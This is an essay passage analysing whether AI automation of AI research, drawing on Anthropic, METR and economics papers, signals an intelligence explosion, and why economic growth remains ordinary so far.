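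The true figure is probably below 9 percent, since Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. People's work is also only one part of research. If it has a weight of one third and σ is 1, making people four times as productive raises total research effort by 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so its current value could be considerably higher than the average since early 2025.

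The threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of a tenfold improvement. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so 9 percent would already be enough. In the simulations of efficiency and capability, uncertainty about the pace of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

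### Faster coding and finished research

AI laboratories report that their work is being automated rapidly. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

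These percentages don't translate directly into faster research. Anthropic weights each kind of work by the staff time it takes. If machines did their share well and quickly, and people moved entirely to the remaining 74 percent of the work, the total amount of thinking would rise by about 35 percent. That is a substantial gain, but much smaller than one might expect from the figure for code.

The gains also shrink as the measure gets closer to useful results. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but they estimated their own productivity gain at fourfold. Workers in METR's broader survey reported a gain of at most twofold. An earlier study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that many code changes that pass a standard automated test would not be good enough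 for the actual project.

Writing code may now take little effort, while deciding what to build and checking the result still take a lot. AI models are also improving at those decisions. In Anthropic's comparisons of human and AI choices about research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

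Both models of growth are consistent with a large gain in coding and a smaller gain in finished research. The bottleneck is human thinking if new code is delayed mostly by waiting for people to review it, or tools if the delay is mostly due to a shortage of chips for testing. The published figures don't distinguish between the two delays, and each laboratory chooses which figures to publish.

### Vinding's forecast of an AI slowdown

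In an appendix added to his essay in March 2023 and last updated in September 2024, Vinding argued that AI progress would probably slow within a few years. He expected computing costs to become unsustainable, memory chips to fall behind processors, and high-quality training text to run out, likely before 2026 according to a study he cited. ABS-CBN's *Is AI's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* (2024) also reported "a quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley" that breakthroughs from large AI models might be slowing down.

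Progress has instead sped up on one widely used measure. METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that this length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 to 2025. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. The tasks mostly involve software and research, so the measure may overstate progress elsewhere. Still, it shows no sign of the slowdown Vinding expected.

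Part of the explanation is that developers found a way round the shortage of text. They now train models on their own attempts at mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. Vinding had mentioned that AI might generate its own training data, but he still thought a slowdown more likely. The commenter on his essay had expected this kind of workaround for existing limits.

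Although the forecast failed, the progress did not necessarily come from thinking alone. By one estimate, only about 46 percent of the growth in task length came from better software, and the rest from more computing power. The computing used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The limits Vinding described may therefore be real but further away than he thought.

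His economic forecast has held up much better. In the same appendix, he gave less than a 10 percent chance that either the American or the world economy would more than double by 2027, and neither has come close to doubling.

### Why fast AI progress is not yet evidence about economic growth

AI can advance quickly while the economy grows at its usual pace because AI research is unusually easy for machines to speed up. Most of the work happens on computers, success can be measured clearly in many ways, and developers can use an improved system almost immediately. Progress in biology, by contrast, may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

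Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research requires only narrow capabilities, so AI might make extraordinary progress in programming and mathematics while doing little for construction or nursing. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

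Ordinary growth today is not strong evidence against a later explosion, either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn a task from data that people and machines produce by doing it. A few sectors with plenty of data can automate quickly, and their output generates more data for the same sectors, while people continue to do most of the work in other sectors for a long time. Yet growth eventually explodes in this model if the economy can also accumulate capital. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, decades of nearly normal growth can also precede an explosion.

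Better AI could also run into delays outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even AI systems far more capable than people might not greatly speed up technological progress in general. Scientific experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and firms have to comply with regulations.
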